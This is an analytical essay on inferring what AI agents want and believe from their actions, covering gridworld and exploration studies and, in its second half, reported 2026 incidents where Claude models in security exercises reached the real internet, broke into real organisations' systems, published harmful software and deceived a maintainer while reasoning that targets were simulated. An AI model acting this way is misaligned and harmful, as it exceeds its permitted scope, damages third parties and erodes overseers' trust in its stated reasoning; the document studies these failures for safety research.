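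Then they added a key. In some grids a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the agent needed the key. In others they removed the door, which made the key useless. They also built grids with two equally short routes to the goal and a useless key on one of them, and compared these with the same grids without the key. They ran about 100 trials of each.

| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that picked up the key |
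|---|---|---|
| Key needed to open a door | 100% | 100% |
| Useless key, no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two equally short routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes, no key | 75.5% | – |

When there was no door, 97% of the agent's moves were optimal, and 75% of the rest took it closer to the key. That 75% should be compared with what chance would produce. On an open grid, a random move has at most an even chance of bringing the agent closer to a given square. The chance is higher for a suboptimal move if the key lies in the opposite direction from the goal, because moving away from the goal then brings the agent closer to the key.

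The two-route grids give clearer evidence. If the routes are otherwise alike, an agent indifferent to the key should take each about half the time, and 67.3% is well above that. The drop in success from 75.5% to 71.4% is much less convincing, since chance alone would often produce a four-point gap between two sets of 100 runs.

### What the key's pull could mean

The agent could see the key and had read what keys do, so it had nothing to learn by fetching it. One remaining explanation is a weak preference for keys. Suppose each step lowers the agent's utility by 1, and it chooses between whole routes by softmax with $\beta = 1$. If a key adds about 0.7, the agent would choose a route with a key over an equally long one without it 67% of the time. It would make a two-step detour for the key about 22% of the time, not far from the 17% of runs in which GPT-OSS-20B picked up a key when there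 was no door. So a preference smaller than the utility lost in one step could account for both results, although the real detours varied in length.

Arghal and colleagues instead suggest that the model acts out of habit. In language models' training text, keys often mean progress in a game, and the model may not always suppress this association when its instructions give it a different goal.

The agent may also have misread the task. The instructions described doors and keys even when the grid had no door. They said that the agent must pick up the key before opening a door, and that it should go to the key first if a door blocked its path. The example grid contained both objects, and every turn stated whether the agent was carrying the key. A model that overlooked the condition "if a door blocks your path" would fetch the key as a required step. The agent left the key alone in 83% of runs,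 so most runs can't have involved this mistake.

These explanations predict different things. If the habit comes from the word "key", it should weaken when the researcher gives the object a random name but keeps its description the same. If the agent misread the task, the habit should disappear when the researcher deletes the instructions about doors. A preference for the object should survive both changes, and the researcher could measure its strength by placing the key one, two or four steps off the shortest route. A choice between equally short routes can't measure strength, because even the slightest preference is enough to decide it.

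An agent might also take the key in case it has missed a door. Even an agent that is shown everything may be unsure that it has read the grid correctly, and taking the key adds no steps when the route through it is equally short.

### Seeing the grid and knowing it

Arghal and colleagues checked what information the agent had by training probes, small classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal activity. Their best probes identified the contents of a square about 70% of the time. These probes tended to place the agent and the goal in roughly the right area but not on the exact square, and they often missed walls.

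The researchers then worked out the best moves on the map that the probes had recovered. Of the agent's moves that were not optimal on the real grid, about 58% were optimal on the recovered map. An observer who knew only the real grid would count those moves as failures to pursue the goal, although the agent may have been pursuing it with a mistaken map. Overall, though, the agent's moves fit the real grid slightly better, with about 87% optimal there and about 83% on the recovered map. The probes had therefore missed some of what the agent knew, and some of the 58% may be coincidence.

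A later study of the same model separates what the agent loses through uncertainty from what it loses by choosing badly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, used probes to estimate the agent's belief state in a fully visible grid with a key and a door, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each state. They then split the value it lost on an average move into two parts:

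$$\text{loss} = \underbrace{\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}[g(a')] - \mathbb{E}[g(a)]}_{\text{belief-action gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} g(a')\big] - \max_{a'}\mathbb{E}[g(a')]}_{\text{value of perfect information}}$$

Here $a$ is the move the agent made, $g$ is the value of the state a move leads to, and the averages are over the states the agent might be in. The first part is how much the agent lost by not taking the best move given its beliefs. The second part is the value of information, as in the example of the visitor and the two doors, when the porter knows everything.

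Over 3,194 moves, the belief-action gap averaged 0.47 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.27 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, the value of perfect information rose from 0.21 to 0.31, although it should be zero for an agent that has correctly read a fully visible grid. Either the agent was still unsure of its position or the probes' estimates of its beliefs were uncertain. The probes are a plausible cause, since their accuracy at finding the agent's exact square fell from 35% before reasoning to 13% after it, while the agent's moves became more consistent with its estimated beliefs. The inferred values are also rough. Those inferred after reasoning predicted 45% of the agent's moves in new positions, compared with 25% for guessing.

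In three cases the model walked into a wall after correctly answering, in a separate query, that the way was blocked. This behaviour doesn't fit a preference for walls or ignorance of them, and it shows that a model can have the relevant information without acting on it.

### When exploring is the right move

If part of the map is hidden, an observer needs to know whether exploring made sense at that moment. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) determined this from an agent's moves, without assuming anything about its strategy, in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*. Their agent learns what a square contains only by stepping on it. Some squares hold tasks, and some tasks can be done only after others. The final task is the goal. The tasks have random names such as D7UX, so the agent can't guess their order from the names.

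A task is ready once the agent has found it and completed whatever it depends on. What the agent should do next depends on which tasks are ready and whether it knows of any squares it hasn't visited.

| Situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| No task is ready | Explore |
| The goal is ready | Exploit, by going to the goal |
| Another task is ready and no unvisited squares remain | Exploit, by going to a ready task |
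| Another task is ready and unvisited squares remain | Either |

A move is never an error if it completes a task or enters a new square. Otherwise it is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any square worth going to. This isn't strict enough when there are several such squares, because an agent could shuttle between two of them for ever and get closer to one of them with every step. Park and colleagues therefore keep a score of how repetitive the agent's movement has been since it last made progress:

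$$S = (E - V + 1) + \sum_{\text{links}} \max(m - 2, 0) + \sum_{\text{squares}} \max(m - 2, 0)$$

$V$ is the number of different squares the agent has visited, $E$ is the number of different links between neighbouring squares it has used, and $m$ is the number of times it has used each link. The first term counts closed loops. When several squares are worth going to, any move that raises $S$ is an error. For example, an agent in the middle of a corridor might step up, return, step down and return. The rule allows one look in each direction, but the last move is an error because it puts the agent on the middle square for the third time.

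Park and colleagues tested 13 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on maps of different sizes and shapes. They classed a mistake as an exploration error if the agent should have been exploring, an exploitation error if it should have been exploiting, and both if either would have been appropriate. Exploration error (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for almost all the variation in success between models (R² = 0.947), while exploitation error accounted for almost none (R² = 0.006).

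As Park and colleagues acknowledge, the task design partly explains this result, because an agent can't complete a task it hasn't found. A stuck agent also keeps making errors until it runs out of steps, while a successful one stops. But there is some evidence that exploring caused the success. When the researchers added a sentence telling GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration, it made fewer exploration errors and succeeded more often than with any other instruction they tried.

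Many of the models that failed may not have found what they needed to reach the goal, but an observer who judged by results would conclude that they cared less about it.

### Two ways to reach every goal

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded in every run and explored about equally until halfway through. After that, Claude tended to head straight for its target through familiar squares, while Gemini kept entering new squares on the way. In one example, Claude avoided unvisited squares even though a route through them would have been just as short.

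Gemini's route could be useful if some tasks were still missing, because a new square might hold one of them. If the goal was already ready, exploring couldn't help, and curiosity, habit or chance would better explain the detours through new squares. Park and colleagues' rule can't distinguish these possibilities, because it never counts a step into a new square as an error. An observer who took the route as a sign that Gemini wanted something in those squares would make Nora's mistake about café B.

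How much an agent explores can depend on its instructions. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a study of exploration by language-model agents, gives the agent a prompt that describes it as curious and makes understanding the environment its goal. The prompt therefore asks for behaviour that an observer who hadn't seen it might take for curiosity. Amayuelas and colleagues define curiosity by how a system works, so under their definition the number of squares an agent visits wouldn't settle whether it is curious.

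### Losing track looks like losing interest

Park and colleagues also gave some agents a running summary of the squares they had visited, those they could still visit and the tasks they had found. Although the agents could already work all of this out from earlier messages, the summary raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 63% to 93% and cut its exploration error rate from 0.30 to 0.05. It raised the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a smaller Google model, from 52% to 89%. Much of the agents' apparent reluctance to explore was therefore a failure to keep track of earlier information, as it was for the simulated agents that forgot what they had seen.

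At least some newer models still have this problem. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) tests agents that see only part of an image at a time and must move to see the rest. Gemini 3.6 Flash went back to places it had already seen on 16.3% of its moves when it kept its notes as ordinary text, and on 6.1% when it kept them as a grid map. GPT-5.6-Terra covered 71% of the image when it relied on all its earlier views, and 81% with a map. At a harder level, 46% of its moves were revisits even with the map. The effect of the map suggests that a good share of revisits come from poor memory, though an observer might mistake them for checking or a preference for certain places.

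The meaning of names also affects exploration. When Park and colleagues replaced the random names with the steps of cooking pasta, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45% and it made fewer exploration errors. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate stayed at 25%, but it made more exploration errors and far fewer exploitation errors. Familiar words can therefore change where a model goes even when its task stays the same. This makes a habit picked up from training text a more plausible explanation for the behavior with the useless key, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

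### Finding an answer and wanting it

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete answers where agents would find them. In Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, the team added a file called solution.sh to the agent's working folder. Three models found the file in 79 to 81% of runs and used it in 37 to 50%. The researchers did the same in SWE-Bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software. In AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for everyday jobs, the answer was a command described in its help text as returning the complete solution.

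Coming across the answer is very weak evidence that the agent wanted one. The file appears as soon as the agent lists the contents of its folder, an ordinary first step for almost any task. If agents that want a ready-made answer and agents that don't are equally likely to list the folder, the file's appearance does not help distinguish them.

Ignoring the answer is only slightly more informative. Suppose an observer initially considers an agent equally likely to be willing or unwilling to use a ready-made answer it notices. The table uses the results for GPT-OSS-120B, a larger version of Arghal and colleagues' model, and assumes that a willing agent uses an answer it has come across as often as GPT-OSS-120B did.

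| Tasks | Came across the answer | Used it | Used it, out of the runs that came across it | Probability that the agent is willing, after it ignores one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% | 35% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% | 45% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 50% |

In AppWorld, a willing agent and an unwilling one would behave almost identically, so an observer would learn almost nothing from seeing the agent ignore the command.

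To test whether the agents were deliberately refusing the answers, Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agents' reasoning in the runs where an agent saw the answer and didn't use it. The model found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. In at most 5% of these runs, depending on the model and the tasks, the agent showed a preference for solving the problem without help. In at least half of the runs, the agent's reasoning never mentioned the answer. This evidence is limited because a model's written reasoning can leave out things that affected its choice.

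Changes to the test setup support the same conclusion. GPT-OSS-120B used the file in 53% of runs, up from 37%, when a message sent after it found the file asked it to consider whether anything it had seen might be relevant. When the instructions told it to find and run the file, it did so in 95% of runs. More reasoning also raised its use of the file, from 11% at the lowest reasoning level to 37% at the highest. If the agent had been avoiding the answers on principle, more reasoning should not have made it so much more likely to use them.

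Using the file isn't clear evidence of wanting the answer either. Engländer and colleagues counted any command that mentioned the file, so opening it to see what was inside (an information-seeking action) counted the same as running it (a pragmatic one). They call the missing behaviour "environmental curiosity", but an agent could open the file just because an answer to the task is useful.

Agents do much better when the thing they find is what the task asked for. In *You Know What I Mean* (2026), an agent has to find the item that someone refers to in a conversation. Stronger models picked the right item 87 to 91% of the time once it appeared in their search, and 70 to 92% of their failures happened before it appeared. So agents can recognise something they are looking for, and the planted answers may go unused because nobody told the agents to look for them.

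### Looking too little

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, treat a failure to gather information as evidence about motivation. They define goal-directedness as how far an agent uses its abilities to achieve the goal it has been given, and score it by comparing its result with two others:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{result of random choices}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{result of random choices}}$$

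A score of 1 means that the agent did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did badly. In the information-gathering task, it has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has an error of about 10%. The researchers separately ask the agent to estimate the height of a single block, then simulate choosing the two tallest blocks with errors as large as the agent's. If random pairs average 15 cm, full use of the agent's ability would give 16.2 cm and its own towers average 15.8 cm, it scores about 0.67.

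This is a better test than counting successes, because it doesn't count a model as unmotivated just because it measures poorly. Most of the models from early 2025 fell short. All of them took fewer measurements per block when they had to build something than when they only had to measure. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure each several times, and then built a poor tower.

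Taking fewer measurements would be sensible if it didn't affect which blocks a model chose. A block's height matters in the single-block task, but only the order of the heights matters in the tower task, so a model needn't remeasure a block that is clearly the shortest. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the tower instead of the number of measurements, and most models built worse towers than they could have.

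A low score still doesn't show that the agent lacked the goal of building a tall tower, because it may have had other goals too. Suppose an agent is choosing between two blocks for the second place in the tower, and after one measurement each they seem to differ by 0.5 cm. If both are about 7.5 cm tall, knowing for certain which is taller would add about 0.2 cm to the tower on average. A model trained to finish quickly could reasonably skip the several extra steps needed to gain that 0.2 cm. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained models to be brief or to finish on time, and that the score covers only the goal in the instructions.

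The score can also be wrong in the other direction. Measuring carries no penalty in this task, so an agent that measured every block a hundred times because it liked measuring would score as highly as one that did it for the tower. The researchers also found that weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement, so they warn that a count of measurements can't separate deliberate behaviour from habit.

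### Paying to look

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested agents that had to collect keys and leave through a door on a grid they could see only in part. The agents could spend energy to see further for one step or to reveal the contents of nearby squares. Four of the five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, gathered most of their information in the first few steps and then mostly moved. Similarly, the newcomer tries café B on the first day, when there is the most time to use what they learn.

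Conditions on the grid changed every 25 steps, the agent was moved every 50, and hazards spread. An agent that understood this would have had new reasons to look later in the game. Some agents failed to adjust after a change, so the lack of later looking doesn't show that the agents were satisfied with what they knew.

In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in a text-based world, then quizzed them on where things were, how the rooms connected and which boxes were locked. If an agent had never been anywhere that would have shown it the answer, the correct response was that it couldn't know. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks and got 50% of the quiz right, while Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, completed 34% and got 59% right. The scores show that success at a task is a poor guide to what an agent has found out. They don't show that Qwen3-32B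 explored better, because the right answers depended on where each model had been. The agents did worst on properties that they could learn only by trying something, such as whether a box was locked. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a weak tendency to explore when the task doesn't require it.

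## What can be concluded when an AI system probes its surroundings?

In the laboratory tests, researchers knew what an agent could reach, and its moves affected nobody outside the test. In 2026, several AI agents reached the real internet from security exercises that their testers thought were sealed off. Some of these agents worked hard to find out where they were and others hardly tried, but this difference may not mean that the first group was careful and the second careless.

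Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published at the end of July 2026, described three such incidents. In each, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it has to break into a practice target and retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected, and it gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and published a much longer assessment of why the models had behaved this way.

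### From mistaken belief to biased reasoning

The July account attributed the incidents mainly to the models' mistaken belief that the real systems they found were part of the exercise, since they had been told they were offline. Anthropic called this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model during a test). It found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and was somewhat reassured that the newest model had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

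By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had identified two faults in the models. The first was motivated reasoning, since the models may have interpreted signs that they were on the real internet in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The second was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company still hadn't settled whether the models knew where they were. The September assessment kept both faults but called the first biased reasoning. It also conceded that the July account should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

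The July mistake is easy to make. An agent that acts on a real system may wrongly think the system is simulated, or it may know the system is real and not much care, and the action looks the same in both cases. The models' written reasoning kept mentioning a simulation, which seemed to show that they believed they were in one. But an agent with a reason to continue also has a reason to write that continuing is harmless, so the reasoning needs explaining just as the action does.

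Some of the July account was still accurate. The models never tried to hide what they had done, and they stayed on the assigned exercise throughout.

### What the research model's tests were worth

One incident involved an internal research model roughly as capable as Claude Mythos 5, a leading Anthropic model of mid-2026. It worked on its practice target as intended until the test environment automatically shut the target down after 24 hours. While looking for the missing target, the model reached the public internet. It then used about 50,000 tokens (short words or parts of words) testing and reasoning about whether this internet was real.

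The AI system decided that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It assumed nearby machines were other players' targets and gained access to one company's systems. About 600 actions after deciding it was in a replica, it recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

The tests look like a sign of conscience, because an agent that didn't mind harming real people would seem to have no reason to ask whether they were real. The value of information gives a more complicated answer. Suppose the model puts the probability that the systems in front of it are real at $r$. If they are simulated, going on is worth $v$ to it, since it may find the flag. If they are real, going on loses it $h$. Stopping is worth 0. A test that settled the question would be worth

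$$\text{VOI} = (1-r)\,v - \max\big(0,\ (1-r)\,v - r\,h\big) = \min\big((1-r)\,v,\ r\,h\big)$$

Suppose $r = 0.5$ and $v = 10$. With $h = 2$, the model would go on without a test, and the test is worth 1 because it might prevent a loss. With $h = 30$, the model would stop without a test, and the test is worth 5 because it might allow the model to go on. The test is worth nothing if $h$ is zero, because an agent that cared only about the flag would go on regardless, or if $v$ is zero, because an agent that cared only about avoiding harm could simply stop.

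An AI system may test its surroundings both because it is concerned about harm and because it is looking for permission to continue. A rational agent would run such tests only if it could gain by continuing but could lose by continuing in the wrong place. The more it could lose, the more valuable the test is to it as a source of permission.

The tests don't show why the model wanted to know whether the company was real, though. It may have been worried about harming a real company, or it may only have wanted to know whether its lost target could still be found. In a replica built for the exercise, the flag might still be somewhere, while on the real internet there was probably no flag to find. An agent with no concern for anyone would still want to know which one it was in before spending hours on a search.

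The researchers replayed the transcript from this point with edited evidence. When the model saw only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real, it never engaged the targets, but it always went on to look for others that might be simulated. A considerate agent would do this, but so would one that only wanted to search where the flag could be. Both explanations also fit the model's decision to stop when it recognised a real company.

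To separate them, an experimenter would have to make a real system useful for finding the flag and see whether the model left it alone. The closest test in the assessment was to ask the model whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. The model answered no in 225 of 300 cases, but in 210 of those 225 it then carried on with the task, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing its plan.

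### Whether the tests were fair

An agent that wants permission can get it by running a fair test and accepting the answer, or by running an unfair test. The way the model interpreted its results suggests that its test wasn't fair. It classified 31% of the evidence it gathered as a sign of a real system, 38% as a sign of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and did not classify the rest. When the researchers showed each piece separately to another copy of the model, without the history, that copy classified 66% as a sign of a real system.

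Some of the gap may be legitimate, because the original model had information that the fresh copy lacked. At one point an address that had worked earlier returned an error in 0.155 seconds, which the model judged too fast for a real connection. Someone who saw only the error couldn't know that the address had worked before. The prompt had also told the model that it was offline, which is a good reason to start out sceptical. A history can justify reading individual results differently, but the fresh copy's 66% is still more than twice the model's own figure.

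The researchers also replayed the whole deliberation and found that the model concluded "simulation" 75% of the time, although the internet was real. A test that errs that often gives very little permission. Suppose the odds were even beforehand and the test always recognises a simulation correctly. After a verdict of "simulation", the probability that the systems are real is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.43$$

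The test's verdict should therefore lower the probability that the company is real only from 50% to 43%. A model that accounted for this should still have stopped if it gave avoiding harm to a real company more than about 1.3 times the weight it gave to getting the flag.

When asked afterwards whether it had been biased, the model conceded the point at least partly in every answer and fully in 60% of them. In 28%, it went further and concluded that the environment was real. But the question was leading. The model was told that it had treated evidence for a simulation as decisive and explained away the rest, and was then asked whether that was biased, so some of its agreement may be deference to the person asking.

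### An exit, and what it revealed

The original exercise gave the research model no working way to give up. The researchers replayed the run with new instructions telling the model that it could end the task without penalty if it believed a failure in the environment had made the task impossible and gave a valid reason. The model ended the task within four turns of discovering that its target was down every time. When they replayed from the period in which it was testing whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns only 40% of the time.

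Anthropic reads this as a sign that the model was at least somewhat hesitant to engage with systems that might be real. The 100% figure is weak evidence for that, because the model had not yet begun to consider whether the internet was real. Its target was unresponsive, and it had an acceptable way to stop. The figure does show that the model wasn't attached enough to the flag, or curious enough about its surroundings, to search rather than stop.

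The fall to 40% is more informative, because the model had more turns in which to leave. By then it was considering that there might be other targets, and an agent that thinks the flag may still be there to find no longer meets the condition for leaving. The tests may have given the model a reason to continue that it lacked before. Another possible explanation is that the model became harder to interrupt after more work on the problem.

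The fourth incident shows even more clearly why a working exit matters. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own practice target, recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to abort it, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times over the run, and in between it broke into a third party's systems. Someone who saw only the break-in would conclude that the model badly wanted the flag. The attempts to quit suggest that it would have preferred to stop. Still, it never asked whether it had permission to be where it was, and only 1% of its written reasoning raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated party.

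### A model that barely tested

Claude Mythos 5 behaved very differently from the research model. It reached the real internet within about 30 actions. The run lasted almost 1,900 actions, and the model spent most of the rest of it preparing and publishing harmful software in a public library. The software reached 15 outside systems, and the model gained access to a real security company's database. It never systematically tested whether any of this was real.

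By the formula above, a test has no value to an agent that is already certain or has nothing to lose. Certainty doesn't fit the early part of the transcript. At action 81 the model remarked that the site's defences seemed like those of the real internet, and at action 82 it wrote that publishing there would then be a real attack and not acceptable. It then decided it was fairly confident that the environment was simulated. Five times, when it saw signs that the environment was real, it noted that its next step would work either way. An agent for which the information has no value would reason this way, though none of the five steps was itself harmful.

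The formula leaves out another reason not to look. Free information can't have negative value for an agent that updates its beliefs honestly, because the agent can always ignore it. But an agent that needs to think its surroundings are simulated in order to continue might avoid testing them, because a test could clearly show that they are real.

The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%. The research model's 31% covers only the period when it was debating the question, so the difference between the two models is probably smaller than the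 gap between these figures.

An honest observer who started out nearly certain of a simulation would soon have changed its mind. Suppose the prompt's claim that there was no internet access justifies a starting probability of only 1% that the systems are real, and that each result is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Five such results raise the probability to about 71%. The results aren't independent, since whoever built one convincing replica of a website might have built them all, so the probability would rise more slowly. Still, it should not fall, and the model's stated view moved the wrong way. The researchers paused the run at different points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Just after committing to the plan, the model allowed for the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250 it did so in about 15%, and by the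 time it published the software, in almost none.

The figure jumped back to around 40% after the second of two compactions, in which the system replaces a long history with a summary to make room. The compaction changed how much of its own earlier reasoning the model could see, while the world and the exercise stayed the same.

### Changing the evidence while the task stays fixed

The most informative experiments changed what the models seemed to believe without changing their task. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the researchers edited the preceding output to include signs of a real system, such as genuine security certificates, or signs of a fake one. With the realistic signs, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays in every condition. In replays from an earlier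 point, when it was still only looking around, it did so roughly 74% to 89% of the time.

A softmax model shows what this could mean. With the same symbols as before, the log-odds of going on rather than stopping are

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{go on})}{P(\text{stop})} = \beta\big[(1-r)\,v - r\,h\big]$$

If the model's belief that the target is real rises by $\Delta r$, the log-odds of going on fall by $\beta(v+h)\,\Delta r$, where $v+h$ is how much better the model does by acting on a simulated target than on a real one. If $\beta(v+h)$ is 4 and the edits really raised the model's belief from 10% to 60%, the rate of going on should fall from 45% to 10%. If the rate hardly changes, either whether the target is real has little effect on the model's choice, or the edits changed its stated belief more than its actual belief.

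Another edit rules out complete indifference. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulated copy, Mythos 5 never published by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Together, the edits suggest a threshold. An agent that chooses consistently goes on as long as $r$ is below $v/(v+h)$. If it goes on while thinking there is an even chance that the target is real, harming real people can't matter more to it than the flag does. If it goes on at 90%, the harm matters at most a ninth as much. Such an experiment can at most limit how much weight the agent gives to one thing relative to another, and only if we know the agent's actual belief. The 88% is only the share of replays in which the model mentioned a possibility, which it may have thought 5% or 95% likely.

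The same method separated two beliefs in the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The model knew the company was real and said so 89% of the time when asked, but it also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. The table gives the share of replays in which each model continued. The researchers measured this differently for each model, so only figures for the same model are comparable.

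| Model | What the researchers changed | Replays in which the model went on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the target was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a flat statement that it was real | 0% by the original route |
| Research model, on meeting a real company | Nothing | 94.5% |
| Research model | Made the company look fictional | 100% |
| Research model | Started its reasoning with a neutral sentence | 86% |
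| Research model | Started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's message prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 responded strongly to signs that it lacked permission, but not to further signs that its environment was real, which gave it no new information. After the notice, nearly all of its remaining activity was reading. Its false belief that it was authorised therefore explains part of its behaviour, though it had hardly examined that belief. It questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays, and whenever the researchers asked who had authorised it, it conceded that nobody had.

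For Mythos 5, the flat statement that a host is not a copy built for the exercise means that the host is real and also implies that it is out of bounds. The model may therefore have stopped either to avoid harm or to stay within the rules. Only separate edits for each belief, like those for Opus 4.7, could show which reason applied.

The research model's result shows that the July account was too optimistic about the newest model. The model did stop by itself in the real run, but only 5.5% of the replays from that point stopped within ten actions. One decision to stop is therefore weak evidence of a settled preference for stopping, just as one visit to a café was weak evidence of liking it. Starting the model's reasoning with a neutral sentence raised the rate of stopping to 14%, so an interruption has some effect whatever its content.

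### Words, beliefs and momentum

If the edits changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it believed, its written reasoning can't serve as a measure of belief. Several results weakly support this interpretation. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read (27% versus 13%). When it gave a chance of real harm, such as 10%, and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back in only 7%.

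The researchers also used a tool that describes the network's internal activity in ordinary language. Of 234 actions for which the model's reasoning referred to a simulation, 44 carried an internal signal meaning roughly "this is real". The tool's descriptions can include made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive by itself.

Momentum could explain the behavior without a hidden belief, since the model may continue what it was already doing. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% of the time when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% of the time when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder.

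Neither the task nor the rule changed over those three turns, yet the model's log-odds of going on rose by about 2.6. One explanation is that a language model tends to continue in the same way as the preceding text. This is simpler than supposing that the model came to want the flag more, as an observer who took it for an agent with fixed goals and beliefs would probably conclude. The tendency would also help explain why the model's view of its surroundings hardened as the run went on and loosened after a compaction. The researchers saw the same pattern in the other two incidents they analysed closely.

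The length and persistence of a search are poor measures of how much an AI system wants what it is searching for, because momentum from earlier actions can keep the search going. The system's goals are still relevant, since something has to start the run of actions, and momentum doesn't excuse its behavior.

The starting assumption may have come from training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model called reckless or dishonest acts acceptable because, as it correctly judged, the websites or programs it was using were simulated. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulated settings may tend to assume a setting is simulated whenever they are unsure. The company had also removed from Mythos 5's training some early environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and now considers that removal a mistake. In a later experiment, training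 with more of these environments lowered the model's average score for biased reasoning to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale where 10 is worst.

### How far the replays can be trusted

Most of the replays began partway through a transcript, after the model had already done questionable things, so some of the later misbehaviour may be a continuation of the earlier. This affects the absolute rates more than the comparisons, since every condition starts from the same history. It also makes it risky to apply the rates to a model that starts afresh. In longer replays, another Claude model simulated the responses of the outside systems, and the simulated responses can't match the real ones perfectly.

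The researchers used language models to grade most of the outputs and couldn't check every grade by hand. They are more confident in the differences between conditions than in any single percentage. The models' answers also changed with the wording of the questions, so it matters whether an investigator asks "What's going on?" or asks whether the model is connected to the real internet. Each detailed analysis covers essentially one transcript, chosen because something went wrong in it.

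Anthropic also arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and employees, under an initial eight-week agreement that could be extended. No findings from that investigation appear to be public as of early December 2026. METR staff published a separate review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but they worked only from the company's internal risk report of August and had no access to the transcripts, so their review can't confirm or correct the account of the incidents.

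Besides replaying an incident, the researchers built complete simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the belief that at least part of the situation was fake. This doesn't show that the belief caused the harm, because the same pattern would appear if a model that was already going to act produced the belief as a justification. A simulated exercise can't distinguish these explanations, because the belief is true there.

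### When the model says that people would be harmed

A separate incident further weakens the explanation from mistaken belief. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave the models internet access during its own security exercise. In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and deceived the project's maintainer in the attempt. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

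Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 again often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. A mistaken belief can't explain those attacks unless the model's stated belief differs from the one it acts on. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other developers. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

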